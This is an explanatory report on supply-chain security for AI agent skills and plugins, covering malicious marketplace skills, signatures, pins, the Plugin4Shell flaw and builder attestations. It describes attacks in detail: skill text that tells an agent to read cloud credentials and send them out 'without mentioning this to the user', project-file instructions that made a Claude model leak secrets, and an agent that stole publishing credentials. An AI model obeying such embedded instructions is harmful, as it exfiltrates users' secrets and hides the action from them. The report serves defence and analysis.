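# Behavioural testing and community trust signals as evidence for trusting third-party AI agent skills and plugins

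## What an agent skill can do and what a user must decide before installing one

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, read and write files, and call online services. People extend their agents with add-ons that strangers write and share, much like browser extensions. One popular kind is the skill, a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced skills in its coding agent Claude Code in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard two months later. The rival coding agents Codex CLI and Gemini CLI also support skills.

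Installing a skill usually gives a stranger's work the same access to the machine that the user has. The evidence that this is safe may include a signature, the author's description, a star count, a scan result and perhaps a trial run in isolation. Each of these can be genuine even if the skill is harmful.

### Skills, plugins and tool servers

At its simplest, a skill is a directory containing one file, SKILL.md. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the file opens with a name and a short description, followed by guidance in plain language, and the author can add further documents and scripts. For *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected every skill on ClawHub, a large public marketplace, and found that 44.3% contained code and the rest contained only text.

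A plugin is a bundle installed as one unit. In Claude Code, it can contain skills, tool servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session or after each edit. A tool server is a separate program that gives the agent functions to call, such as querying a database. It is usually called an MCP server, after the Model Context Protocol, the standard it follows. It can run on the user's machine or on someone else's. Benjamin Kapner, writing for Red Hat in August 2026, pointed out that the operator of a remote server can change what it returns without changing anything the user installed. The word "extension" here means any skill, plugin or tool server from a third party.

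### From the listing to the running script

A stranger could write a skill for filling in PDF forms, which is Anthropic's own example, and upload the folder to a marketplace. In early February 2026, the marketplace ClawHub required only that the publisher (the person or account that releases a skill) have a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News.

In a Claude Code session, the install command first opens a pane that can list the skills, hooks and servers the plugin will install. According to Anthropic's documentation, the pane for a plugin from a custom marketplace may show only that Claude Code will discover the components during installation. Users therefore sometimes agree to install a plugin before seeing what it contains.

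When the agent next starts, it loads the skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (word fragments). The full instructions stay on disk until a request seems to match them. When the user asks for help with a form, the agent opens SKILL.md with a shell command, reads a second file specifically about forms, and runs the folder's Python script to extract the form's fields.

That last step matters most for security. Anthropic explains that only the script's output enters the model's context, so an agent can run a program whose code it has never read. The program also has the user's privileges; in the words of Anthropic's plugin guide, "what the plugin runs, it runs as you." For OpenClaw, a self-hosted personal assistant, the security company Snyk (2026) listed what a skill inherits on installation: a shell, the user's files, stored credentials, the ability to send email and chat messages,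 and a memory that lasts between sessions. Some setups expose less. For example, a skill used through Anthropic's *Agent Skills* interface for programmers runs in a container, an environment separate from the developer's machine.

### Why the text is as dangerous as the code

Kapner gives two versions of a small example skill. The harmless version has the agent open a project's configuration file, confirm that a certain section exists and report any missing keys. The other version adds one paragraph, which tells the agent to first read the user's Amazon cloud credentials and GitHub login file, encode the contents and attach them to a web address on a "telemetry" site. The stated reason is "accurate environment detection", and the paragraph adds that there is no need to mention this to the user.

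A skill's written instructions can direct an agent to open a file of cloud credentials, encode it and send it, just as a malicious script would. No script is needed because the agent already has a shell and acts on what it reads. A code-analysis tool therefore has no code to examine, but a person reading the instructions can detect the theft by asking why checking a configuration file should require cloud credentials.

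A model might refuse malicious instructions, but Kapner recounts a test in which one did not. Researchers at Pluto Security studied Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace that passed text from files in a project folder into a channel the model trusted. They wrote five malicious instructions in the style of ordinary project conventions. All five made Claude Opus 4.6 leak local secrets, and the model flagged none of them. Anthropic closed the report as working as designed, reasoning that a user who trusts a folder also trusts the instructions inside it. Newer models may resist more often, but that is weak protection when the instructions arrive in a skill the user chose to install.

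Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, analysed 157 malicious skills and labelled 632 separate security problems in them. They found 84.2% of the problems in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code. One email skill had the agent blind-copy the attacker on outgoing messages without asking or telling the user.

### Four questions inside "can I trust this?"

No single check can settle whether a skill deserves trust, because the question contains four others, and different evidence bears on each.

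1. Who made it? A signature, which is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a key approved exactly these files, bears on this, and community signals such as reviews and vouching bear on the publisher's record.
2. Are these the files they released? The same signature helps here, as does build provenance, a signed record of the source code and build process behind a release.
3. What does it do? The evidence is the author's own statement (a builder attestation), a scanner's verdict on the files, and a behavioural test, which means running the skill in a controlled environment and judging it by its actions.
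4. Will that stay true? A pin, an instruction to install one exact version identified by a hash of its contents, holds the files still; any later change needs a fresh check.

The answers are largely independent. A well-known publisher can release a bad skill, and a malicious file can arrive unaltered. The fourth question is the easiest to forget. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a Snyk report (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), describes a skill from Moltbook, a site with 1.5 million users at the time. Every few hours, the skill has the agent check for a new version and, if there is one, download its instructions from Moltbook's server. The publisher is known and the text does what it appears to do. Yet Moltbook's operator, or anyone who breaks into the server, could give new instructions to every agent using the skill at any time, and pinning the original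 files would not prevent it.

### Malicious skills and careless ones

The Moltbook skill shows why a publisher's intent should be judged separately from the danger a skill poses. A malicious skill comes from a publisher who means to do harm, while a careless one comes from an honest author but leaves an opening that someone else can exploit.

Li and colleagues studied only carelessly written skills. In one example, a business-travel skill pastes city names and dates into a shell command without checking them. An attacker can exploit this without altering the skill, by sending the user an email in which the "destination" contains a hidden command. The agent copies the destination into the command line, and the computer runs the hidden command. The researchers manually confirmed that 315 ClawHub skills had an exploitable path of this sort. They tried to reproduce 22 of these flaws in a sandbox,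 an isolated environment with no real data in reach, and successfully exploited 21.

The results were different with a live agent. Across 200 skills that the scanner had flagged, the planted command ran in 48.5% of cases, but nearly always because the agent's own shell executed it before the skill started. The skill's own flaw was responsible in 5.0% of cases. The agent was gpt-4o-mini, a small, old model, so the rates may not apply to current ones. Still, the results suggest that a user who picks skills carefully can remain exposed through the agent itself.

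Warnings about outdated components are less worrying than they seem. Li and colleagues found 1,555 skills that relied on a software library version with a publicly known vulnerability, but an agent's input could reach the vulnerable function in only 3.0% of them.

A publisher's honesty and popularity are reasons to doubt bad intent, but they are much weaker reasons to think the code is sound, because honest publishers can still be careless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no sign of malice among the 100 most-used skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, but up to 9% did something risky, such as feeding outside web content to the agent.

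### ClawHavoc

The standard example of malicious skills is a campaign that hit ClawHub, a site for OpenClaw users, in early 2026. The security company Koi checked all 2,857 skills then on the site and found 341 malicious ones. Koi's *ClawHavoc* attributes 335 of them to what appears to be a single operation. Another group, OpenSourceMalware, separately reported the same campaign.

The listings had names like solana-wallet-tracker and youtube-summarize-pro, and their documentation looked professional. Under "Prerequisites", it listed a helper program to install first. Windows users got a ZIP archive with a password, which prevents antivirus software from scanning the contents. It contained a trojan that could log keystrokes. Mac users got a link to a text-sharing page and were asked to paste its contents into the terminal. The pasted command decoded a hidden address and fetched a script from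 it, which then downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer collects keychain passwords, browser data, SSH keys (which open remote servers), Telegram sessions, personal documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The malware was hosted on outside servers, and the skill contained the text that led to it. A signature on the skill's files would still have verified, because they were exactly what the publisher meant to release.

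Some of the six skills outside the main campaign were harder to spot. Two tools for the betting site Polymarket contained what looked like working search code, but a line about 180 lines in opened a remote-control connection whenever the user ran a search. A supposed weather skill read the assistant's credentials file and sent it to a web address. A careful reader of the documentation would have caught the fake prerequisites, but would have had to read the code or watch it run to find the Polymarket backdoor.

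OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, responded by adding a button for reporting skills, and ClawHub began to screen uploads with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the site from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked. On 17 May, one account published two skills that repeated the prerequisite trick almost unchanged, but with a new server.

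### How common malicious skills are

The highest published estimate is more than 70 times the lowest. The table compares Koi's count with figures from the Snyk report, the study by Liu and colleagues, and *MalSkills* (2026), which searched more widely by running a detection tool on skills from seven marketplaces.

| Study | Marketplace and date | What the study counted | Malicious skills | Share |
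|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Every finding that Koi's researcher validated | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | Findings from continued scanning | 824 of over 10,700 | about 7.7% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | ClawHub, plus the top 100 on skills.sh, February 2026 | Flagged skills that staff had time to confirm by hand | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% |
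| *MalSkills* | Seven marketplaces, published March 2026 | Flagged skills that reviewers confirmed by hand | 400 of about 150,000 | 0.27% |
| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Intentional abuse that showed up when the skill ran | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% |

Koi and Snyk looked at the same marketplace within days of each other, so their counts differ mostly because of their methods. Snyk's 76 comes only from completed reviews, and Snyk says it could not review everything its scanners had flagged. Those scanners raised at least one critical alert on 534 skills, or 13.4%. Koi's 341 falls between 76 and 534, roughly where one would expect the true number to be. Alerts alone make a poor estimate. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) reports that one scanner on ClawHub advises against installing up to 45.8% of the skills it has analysed.

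The figure from Liu and colleagues is low for other reasons. They excluded negligent flaws and counted a skill only after they had run it, seen suspicious behaviour and had two reviewers agree, so they treat 157 as a lower bound. Unlike ClawHub, their two marketplaces index skills from public GitHub repositories, which probably inflates the total with ordinary project files not written for a marketplace.

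The malicious share of a marketplace also depends on when it is measured, because a handful of operators produce most of the malicious skills. A single actor made 54.1% of those that Liu and colleagues confirmed. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious ClawHub skills found in the wild and reports that 86.3% used a fake prerequisite, which it attributes to a few large campaigns. One operator's busy week can therefore change the rate for a whole marketplace. Bitdefender Labs examined OpenClaw skills in the platform's first weeks and put the malicious share at about 17%, according to Unit 42. By mid-February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled, but the share had fallen because ClawHub had nearly quadrupled in size.

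The chance that a randomly chosen listing is malicious ranges from about one in 600 to one in eight or higher, depending on the site and the month. Users' risk also depends on the kind of skill they look for. Koi found 111 of its malicious skills among cryptocurrency tools, so someone looking for a wallet tracker in February 2026 faced a much higher risk than someone who stayed with the most-used skills on skills.sh.

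All of these studies describe marketplaces much smaller than today's. Li and colleagues counted 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors on ClawHub in March 2026. When Liu and colleagues updated their collection later in the year, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January. In *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later version of the Snyk study, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues put the number of skills on skills.sh at more than a million. At the lowest rate in the table, that site would list about 1,600 malicious skills.

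## Checking a signature: who published the skill and whether it was altered

On a site with a million listings, nearly every publisher is a stranger, and anyone can copy a name, a logo and a description. A signature is harder to copy because its key either belongs to a name that somebody has checked or at least stays the same from one release to the next. Signatures usually fail because thieves steal keys, authorities certify the wrong applicant, or installers skip the check, and very rarely because of a flaw in the mathematics.

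### How signing works

Signing begins with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash, so the hash can be used in place of the file.

The publisher also has a pair of keys, a private one to keep secret and a public one to hand out. To sign a folder, the publisher's software hashes every file and writes a manifest, a list of each file's path and hash. It then combines the manifest with the private key to produce the signature:

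M = (path₁, H(file₁)), …, (pathₙ, H(fileₙ))

σ = Sign(private key, M)

The user's software first computes Verify(public key, M, σ), which returns true only if the holder of the matching private key signed this exact manifest. It then hashes the files it received and compares each hash with the one listed in the manifest. Changing a single character in any file makes this second check fail.

The user still has to find out whose key it is. ClawHub's *Skillsign* page offers a tool that signs skill folders with keys that publishers generate themselves. Anyone can generate such a key under any name, so the signature shows only that two releases came from the same key holder. That helps from the second release onwards, but for the first release the user has only the publisher's own claim about who they are.

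The traditional remedy is a certificate, a short signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. A certificate authority signs it after checking the applicant's identity. The authority usually has its own certificate from a higher authority, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the user's machine already trusts.

Sigstore, a newer system, removes the need for a long-lived key. According to Red Hat, it issues a short-lived certificate bound to the publisher's identity and records every signature in a public log. There is no permanent key to steal, and publishers can search the log for signatures they didn't make.

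The instructions for clickwork, a Python package, show how to check a Sigstore signature. The user runs a command with a release file, its signature and the identity that should have signed it. For version 1.0.1, that identity is one build script in the project's GitHub repository at that version's tag. If everything matches, the program prints "OK". The user must supply the expected identity because impostors can also get valid Sigstore signatures under their own identities.

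### A signed skill from NVIDIA

The chipmaker NVIDIA signs the skills it publishes for its own software, using a format called OpenSSF Model Signing. The format came from work on AI models, which also consist of many files, and one signature can cover a whole directory. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes the signature as a separate file, skill.oms.sig, next to SKILL.md at the top of the folder. The signature covers every other file in the folder, including the instructions, scripts and reference documents. Because the signature is separate, SKILL.md remains ordinary text that any agent can read.

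To verify cuOpt, NVIDIA's route-planning skill, a user would download the skill's folder, install a free verification program and fetch NVIDIA's root certificate. The user would then run the verification command on the folder, using the signature file and the certificate. The user has to run this check because nothing in the procedure makes an agent refuse an unverified skill.

By default, the check fails if the folder contains a file that the signature does not cover. Adding `--ignore-unsigned-files` allows such files. NVIDIA's documentation recommends the default check for production releases, but the sample commands in its announcement use `--ignore-unsigned-files`.

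Extra files can be dangerous even if every signed file is intact. If a signed Python script imports the standard module `json`, an attacker who adds a file called `json.py` to the script's folder can make Python run that file instead of the real module, because Python looks in that folder first. Desktop software has had a similar gap. In a post republished by GCVE, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits describes planting backdoors in Signal, Slack, 1Password and Chrome by changing executable content that their integrity checks did not cover.

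NVIDIA tells users to download the root certificate from the same GitHub repository that holds the skills. An intruder who controlled that repository could replace the skills, the signatures and the certificate together, and a new user's check would still pass. The check would fail for someone who had saved the original certificate, so keeping one copy and reusing it is safer than downloading it each time.

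NVIDIA's *Release Checklist* puts signing after the security scan and the review, and tells publishers to sign the exact directory that passed. Otherwise someone could change a file between the review and the signature. A user can't confirm from the signature alone that the publisher followed this order. NVIDIA's documentation also states, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." A valid signature doesn't show whether the key holder read the files, whether they are harmless or what the skill might download later.

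### What a pin adds, and how far down it reaches

A pin, which fixes the hash of one version, can also detect alteration, and it doesn't need a key. When the publisher releases an update, a signature check accepts it because the same key signed it, while a pin rejects any new version, whoever wrote it. A pin can therefore protect users from a publisher who turns malicious, which a signature can't do, but it doesn't identify the publisher.

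Pins also don't distinguish small changes from large ones. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) points out that a corrected typo invalidates an earlier review just as a planted backdoor does. The paper proposes giving each component of a skill its own fingerprint, with similar text producing similar fingerprints. That could show which component had changed and which trusted skill a tampered copy came from. The method still needs testing on skills other than those used to tune it.

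In practice, a pin may cover only the top layer of the software. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports on a tool server at the security company Corelight. The configuration named one fixed release and nobody changed it, but over five weeks the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the packages of other people's code that it relies on). Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handled cryptography.

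The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads a Python package and runs it. The project had a lock file listing the exact hash of every dependency, but the launcher did not use it and fetched whatever versions the package's general requirements allowed. Corelight then examined 35 tool servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. It found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would download dependencies from a public registry at each launch, install or image build.

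Corelight fixed this by installing five servers once from hash-pinned lock files, starting them directly and turning off update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, every package list matched the one from installation day. But frozen software becomes outdated. In one server, 40 packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched, and some of those packages were relevant to security.

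### Plugin4Shell

Corelight's pins worked as written but covered too little. A flaw published in September 2026 was worse, because four major coding agents accepted pins but did not enforce them.

A plugin marketplace often stores a link to the publisher's code repository and a commit hash, a 40-character string that identifies one exact snapshot of the code. Somebody reviews that snapshot, and agents are supposed to install only that snapshot. *Plugin4Shell*, from the security company AIR, showed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all requested the right snapshot but did not check that they had received it.

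Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the trick works because git, the system that stores the code, lets people give a branch almost any name, including one that looks exactly like a commit hash. An attacker who controls a plugin's repository waits for the marketplace to pin a harmless snapshot, creates a branch named after that snapshot's 40-character hash, fills it with malicious code and makes it the default. When the agent requests the hash, git finds both a branch and a snapshot with that name and uses the branch. The agent installs the attacker's code and reports a clean installation at the pinned commit.

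The fix is one line that checks which commit is present after the code is fetched and stops if it differs from the pin. Someone who downloads a plugin with git by hand can do the same check by running `git rev-parse HEAD` in the folder and comparing the result with the pin.

Existing users were exposed too. According to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When a marketplace moved its pin to a newer snapshot, the agent fetched the code again, so the swapped code could reach people who had installed the plugin long before, without them clicking anything.

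AIR found the flaw in May and told the companies in June. Their responses, as of September, differed widely.

| Agent | How the attacker could swap the code | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A branch named after the pinned hash | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | The same | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | The same | Microsoft had released no fix |
| Gemini CLI | A default branch named FETCH_HEAD | Google is retiring the program and will not fix it; it recommends moving to its newer agent, Antigravity |

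IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub defended Copilot by saying its own site does not allow branches with names that look like hashes. The researchers replied that Copilot also installs plugins from other hosts. Bitbucket and self-hosted servers do allow such names, so until a fix arrives, Copilot users are safer with plugins hosted on GitHub, though this precaution does not protect Gemini CLI users.

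AIR sells a marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers, so it had a commercial reason to dramatize the flaw. But it had working exploits for all four agents, and the fixes from Anthropic and OpenAI are good evidence that the flaw was real.

Whether signatures would have prevented the attack depends on who the attacker is. Someone who had taken over a repository but lacked the publisher's private key could not have signed the replacement code, so an agent that required a valid signature would have rejected it. But a publisher who planned the attack from the start would have signed both versions. An agent that skips a simple hash comparison might well skip a signature check too.

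### Which marketplaces sign skills

Few users will encounter a signed skill. NVIDIA describes its signing as a public experiment and notes that many registries can identify who uploaded something, but far fewer let users verify the files after download. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, a paper from March 2026, still listed a signing protocol for skill registries as future work. The proposed protocol would resemble Sigstore, with a public log of every skill release.

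ClawHub's own paper listed signing as a proposal on 31 May 2026, and there is little evidence of progress since. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* describes other protections. Publishing creates a version record that nobody can change, each listing gives its source, and plugin records can include hashes (digests) of the downloadable files. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists the four parts of ClawHub's audit page, all of them scanners or risk analysis. One is SkillSpector, the scanner NVIDIA runs before it signs a skill, but ClawHub has not documented a signing step of its own.

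The release notes in OpenClaw's *0.18.0* (2026) connect the new command `clawhub skill verify` only to skill cards, which are structured descriptions of a skill. They do not mention signatures, although the command's name suggests a signature check. The ClawHub security page, OpenClaw's *Security*, did not mention signing in late November either. OpenClaw may be working on signing privately, but a user installing from ClawHub at that point had no documented signature to check.

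Digests are a weaker substitute. The marketplace supplies both the file and its digest, so a match shows that the download arrived intact. It would not expose an intruder who had published through the author's account or broken into the marketplace. The installer also has to check the file against the digest. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42428* (2026), an advisory from April, records that for a time OpenClaw could install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing their integrity data. This flaw was made public five months before Plugin4Shell, which was much the same kind of mistake and which AIR called the first supply-chain vulnerability of the agent ecosystem.

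Red Hat wrote in August that the Claude Code marketplace had no code signing and no pinning by content hash. The statement about pinning seems to conflict with Plugin4Shell, which worked by defeating pins in Claude Code. Pinning is most likely optional for a marketplace, so some listings lead to a reviewed snapshot and others to the publisher's latest upload.

Extensions distributed through general software registries are somewhat better off. Red Hat notes that PyPI and npm, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, already support Sigstore-backed build provenance. This can help users of a tool server published there if its developer turned the feature on and the user's installer checks the provenance record.

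### Valid signatures on malicious software

Widespread signing would not keep malware out. Windows has had signed programs for decades, and *Certified Malware* (Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș, 2017) examined 325 malware samples that carried signatures. The signature was malformed on 136 of them, but the other 189 had valid ones, made with 111 different certificates. Some attackers had stolen keys from legitimate developers. Others had got past the identity checks for a certificate by posing as real companies that did not make software and so had never needed one. The study looked only at signed samples, so it can't show how common signing is among malware, and its figures are almost ten years old.

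In 2026, intruders have often attacked a publisher's whole release process. Techzine's *Checkmarx Jenkins plugin compromised in new supply chain attack* describes how a group called TeamPCP put a backdoor into a plugin from the security company Checkmarx. The altered version appeared under the company's real name in the marketplace for Jenkins, a widely used build tool. TeamPCP had already compromised two other Checkmarx tools in March, and it mocked the company for failing to replace its secrets.

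Pillar Security describes a similar theft, this one by an AI agent. The agent broke into the build pipeline of Trivy, a security scanner, and stole the credentials for publishing to an extension marketplace. It then released a malicious extension that started every major coding agent with the loosest permissions available and instructions to collect SSH keys.

A signature stops this kind of attack only if the intruder has no access to the signing key. Many projects sign automatically in the same system that builds and publishes their releases, so whoever controls that system can also get a valid signature. Sigstore removes the key, but this problem remains. In the clickwork example, the trusted identity is a build script, so altered code would pass the check if an intruder could run that script on it.

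Signing would help more where attackers take over only a repository. AIR reports that such takeovers affected 925 skills already in use, reaching 134,000 agents. If the original maintainers had signed those skills with keys kept on their own machines and the agents had checked the signatures, the new owners' versions would have failed the check.

An attacker who is also the publisher doesn't need to steal anything. In another AIR experiment, a skill the researchers built spread to more than 26,000 agents. The same approach works for anyone who publishes something useful, waits for people to adopt it and then changes it. The signature is valid before and after the change. Pinning the harmless version would protect existing users, provided the agent enforces the pin.

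Faking an identity is easier on skill marketplaces than it was on Windows, because there may be no certificate authority to deceive. Underhill (2026), in *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, reported on people claiming publisher names that users would associate with someone else. A squatter could validly sign skills with their own key. To notice that the name or key was wrong, the user would have to know the right one beforehand, ideally from the publisher's own website.

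Even a correct warning doesn't protect users who install the skill anyway. ClawHub's page for the signing tool Skillsign shows the audit result "Suspicious" just above the install command. The result may be a false alarm, since a program that handles keys is bound to look sensitive, but the page leaves that judgment to the reader. Warnings about missing signatures would currently be even easier to dismiss, because nearly everything on ClawHub is unsigned and users would soon learn to click through them.

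### Withdrawing trust from a key

If a key turns out to be in the wrong hands, the certificate authority can revoke its certificate so that systems stop accepting it. Revocation was slow on Windows, where authorities had revoked only 27 of the 111 abused certificates when Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș published their results. Even after revocation, Windows can still accept a signature with a trusted timestamp from before the revocation date. This rule keeps legitimate old software working, but it can also keep the signatures on old malware valid.

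A case from October 2026 shows that authorities can now act quickly and still leave people exposed. Kudelski Security reports that eight certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had private keys so weak that anyone could calculate them from the public certificates. They could then issue certificates that software would accept as genuine. Six were for websites, and the other two have "CS" in their names, the usual abbreviation for code signing.

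A researcher reported the problem on 17 October, and eMudhra revoked all eight certificates the next day. By 20 October a second authority had revoked its versions and Mozilla had stopped trusting one of the roots above them. But many programs never check whether a certificate has been revoked, and they keep accepting a bad one until someone updates the program. One is the macOS copy of curl, a tool that skills often use to download files. Nobody has confirmed an attack using the weak keys.

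### Why a signature is still worth having

Despite these failures, the result of a signature check needs no interpretation, unlike the results of reviews and scans. Two people who check the same folder against the same certificate get the same answer, and an administrator can write a rule that blocks any skill that fails the check. Star counts don't allow for such a clear rule, and a scanner that advises against almost half of a marketplace leaves most of the decision to the user.

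Signing also makes it possible to hold a publisher to account. Once one release proves malicious, everything else signed with the same key becomes suspect on every site where it appears. That would be useful against the kind of operator that Liu and colleagues found behind more than half of their confirmed malicious skills. But it only works if keys are hard to replace, because an attacker who can make their own keys can use a new one for every skill. Requiring a certificate makes this harder, since the attacker has to deceive an authority each time.

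Revoking a certificate is slow, but it works against every copy of a skill, including those a marketplace can't reach, as long as the user's agent checks for revocation. According to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*, ClawHub can hold, quarantine or revoke a release, which limits its availability on ClawHub's own pages and through its install tools. ClawHub doesn't control copies on other marketplaces. Without signatures, someone who learns that an intruder took over a publisher's account may have to find and delete the affected skills by hand.

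## Weighing what the builder declares about the skill

A signature doesn't show what a skill does. The first information about that usually comes from the builder, who writes a description and may also publish test results or release the skill through a build service that records where the package came from. All of these are builder attestations, but some are much easier to fake than others.

| Statement | Who makes it | Who can check it | What a false one costs |
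|---|---|---|---|
| Description of purpose, permissions and risks | The author | Anyone able to read all the files | Almost nothing for a throwaway account, and a reputation for a known company |
| Published test results | The author, or the author's employer | Anyone with the test tasks, the same agent and money for model calls | Little, and an author who picks easy tasks need not lie at all |
| Build provenance | The build service | Anyone, usually with one free command | A break-in at the build or signing service |

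A malicious author doesn't need to fake the build provenance in the last row, because the build service will accurately record how it built harmful code.

### NVIDIA's release steps

NVIDIA produces most of these statements for its own skills, and its *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes the order. The stated aim is to replace an author's assurances with evidence a reviewer can check.

1. The author writes the skill for a narrow purpose, states the permissions it needs and supplies a file of test tasks.
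2. SkillEvaluator, NVIDIA's open-source testing tool, checks the files. This step includes the SkillSpector security scan and a search for similar skills already in the catalogue.
3. Real agents attempt the tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill, and the tool writes the scores to a file called BENCHMARK.md.
4. The author fixes any high-risk scan findings or records the reason for accepting them, and a reviewer reads the benchmark.
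5. The author completes a skill card, which describes the skill's purpose, owner, output and known risks.
6. NVIDIA signs the folder, and users can verify the signature before installing.

A signed skill can still have a high-risk finding that somebody decided to accept, so the scan report is worth reading. Some signed files may also never have been scanned, because the signature covers every file but the scan skips the evaluation and artifact directories.

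NVIDIA writes, tests and signs these skills itself. Outsiders can rerun the tests, since the tool is free and the tasks ship with the skill, but until someone does, NVIDIA is the only source for the results.

### A test of usefulness

The most elaborate step, the live evaluation, is mainly meant to test whether a skill helps. In August 2026, NVIDIA published average scores for more than 300 skills, each tested with Codex and Claude Code.

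| Dimension | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness of the answer | 46 | 87 |
| Reaching the user's goal | 39 | 78 |
| Loading the skill at the right time | 42 | 82 |
| Avoiding wasted steps | 43 | 78 |
| Security | 97 | 98 |

The large gains in correctness and in reaching the goal are good evidence that the skills help with NVIDIA's products. The next two rows are less informative because an agent without the skill can't earn the points for using it well.

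The security score covers unsafe operations, leaked secrets and unauthorised access during the test. Agents without a skill already scored 97, so skills had almost no room to improve the score, and NVIDIA used it mainly to check that they didn't make security worse. Even if one skill out of 300 scored zero, the average would fall by only about a third of a point.

A user therefore needs the score for the particular skill, and that score is noisy because NVIDIA ran 85% of the skills only once per task. The score also covers only the behaviour that the tasks trigger, so a skill that steals cryptocurrency wallets could get full marks in a sandbox that contains no wallet.

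The skill's author can also supply the tasks. According to NVIDIA's *Tier 3*, a language model can generate them, and the author can edit them freely. A language model also grades each run against the expected answer. This is a reasonable way for an honest team to improve its skill, but a dishonest author would leave out any task that might expose the skill's harmful behaviour.

NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* explains that a skill passes overall if every dimension passes with at least one supported agent. A skill could fail with Codex and still pass overall because it did well with Claude Code, so users should look at the scores for their own agent. The verdict also doesn't depend on the measured improvement, although NVIDIA tells reviewers to hold back skills that don't help.

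These results are starting to appear outside NVIDIA's catalogue. OpenClaw is piloting the live evaluation for official organisations on ClawHub, where an "Evals" tab shows the scores with and without the skill. A high score is a reason to want the skill, but only weak evidence that it is safe.

### Skill cards

The skill card template in NVIDIA's *Write Skill Cards People Can Trust* has fields for the owner, licence, intended use, output, version, and known risks with the measures that reduce them.

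The most useful part is NVIDIA's advice on describing risks. NVIDIA rates "The skill uses APIs" as weak and prefers a statement that the skill sends package names to OSV.dev, a vulnerability database, and should send no source code or secrets. Unlike the weak statement, the stronger one is specific enough for a user to test by watching the network traffic. If source code goes out, the author was wrong or lying.

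A card's format proves little. NVIDIA offers a generator that can fill in every required field for a person to check, so a complete card may have taken only minutes to produce. The malicious ClawHavoc skills also had professional-looking documentation.

NVIDIA's announcement goes too far in concluding that a skill's card saves developers from auditing each install by hand. In its example, a developer wants to know who wrote the cuOpt routing skill, what it accesses and whether anyone has tested the underlying optimiser, and the card answers all three questions. Skipping the audit may be sensible for a signed card from a company the developer already trusts, but the developer would still need to check the claims on a stranger's card.

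A card can be wrong even when the builder is honest. It may state that a skill must not write outside a certain directory when only a sentence in the instructions enforces this. The agent has to interpret that sentence, and *No Attack Required* (2026) points out that different agents, or different runs of the same agent, may read it differently. A limit set in the agent's permission settings is much stronger than the same limit written in the instructions.

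### Comparing the description with the files

The obvious way to check a description is to compare it with what the skill's files do. Wu, Li and Liu automated this comparison in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (2026) and ran it on 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's registry. All three work at Palo Alto Networks, which runs Unit 42.

They began with a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading credentials, sending data over the network and telling the agent to hide something from the user. For each skill, their system builds a set D of declared capabilities and a set A of actual ones, and then computes two differences:

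U = A \ D (capabilities the skill has but doesn't declare)

O = D \ A (capabilities the skill declares but doesn't use)

To build D, a program reads the structured fields in the skill's metadata, and a language model reads the description. To build A, other programs analyse the code while a language model reads the instructions. The model has to quote the passage behind each claim, and the system discards any claim whose quotation isn't in the skill. The code analysis can follow data from one function to another in Python, for example from a password file to a network request, but it only matches patterns within a single file in JavaScript and shell scripts.

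One skill in their tests claimed to edit presentations and declared only file access. Line 31 of one of its scripts decoded a block of scrambled text and ran it, which opened a remote-control connection to an outside computer every 30 seconds. Two language models classified the skill as safe even when given the evidence, and one model's output justified the decoding as necessary for editing presentations. The system still flagged the skill because a fixed rule overrides the model when hidden code of this kind is detected.

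Across the registry, the system found 250,706 mismatches, and 80.0% of skills had at least one. These figures exclude mismatches that the researchers' software couldn't sort into groups, and including them raises the share to 91.0%. Mismatches are therefore normal, and a user can infer little about a skill from a mismatch alone.

Most mismatches looked like carelessness. The researchers classified 163,754 of them by likely intent and put 81.1% in the non-malicious group, which includes 8,004 ambiguous cases, and 18.9% in the malicious group. Many builders seem to have copied a template with permissions their skill never used, or forgotten to mention a capability it needed.

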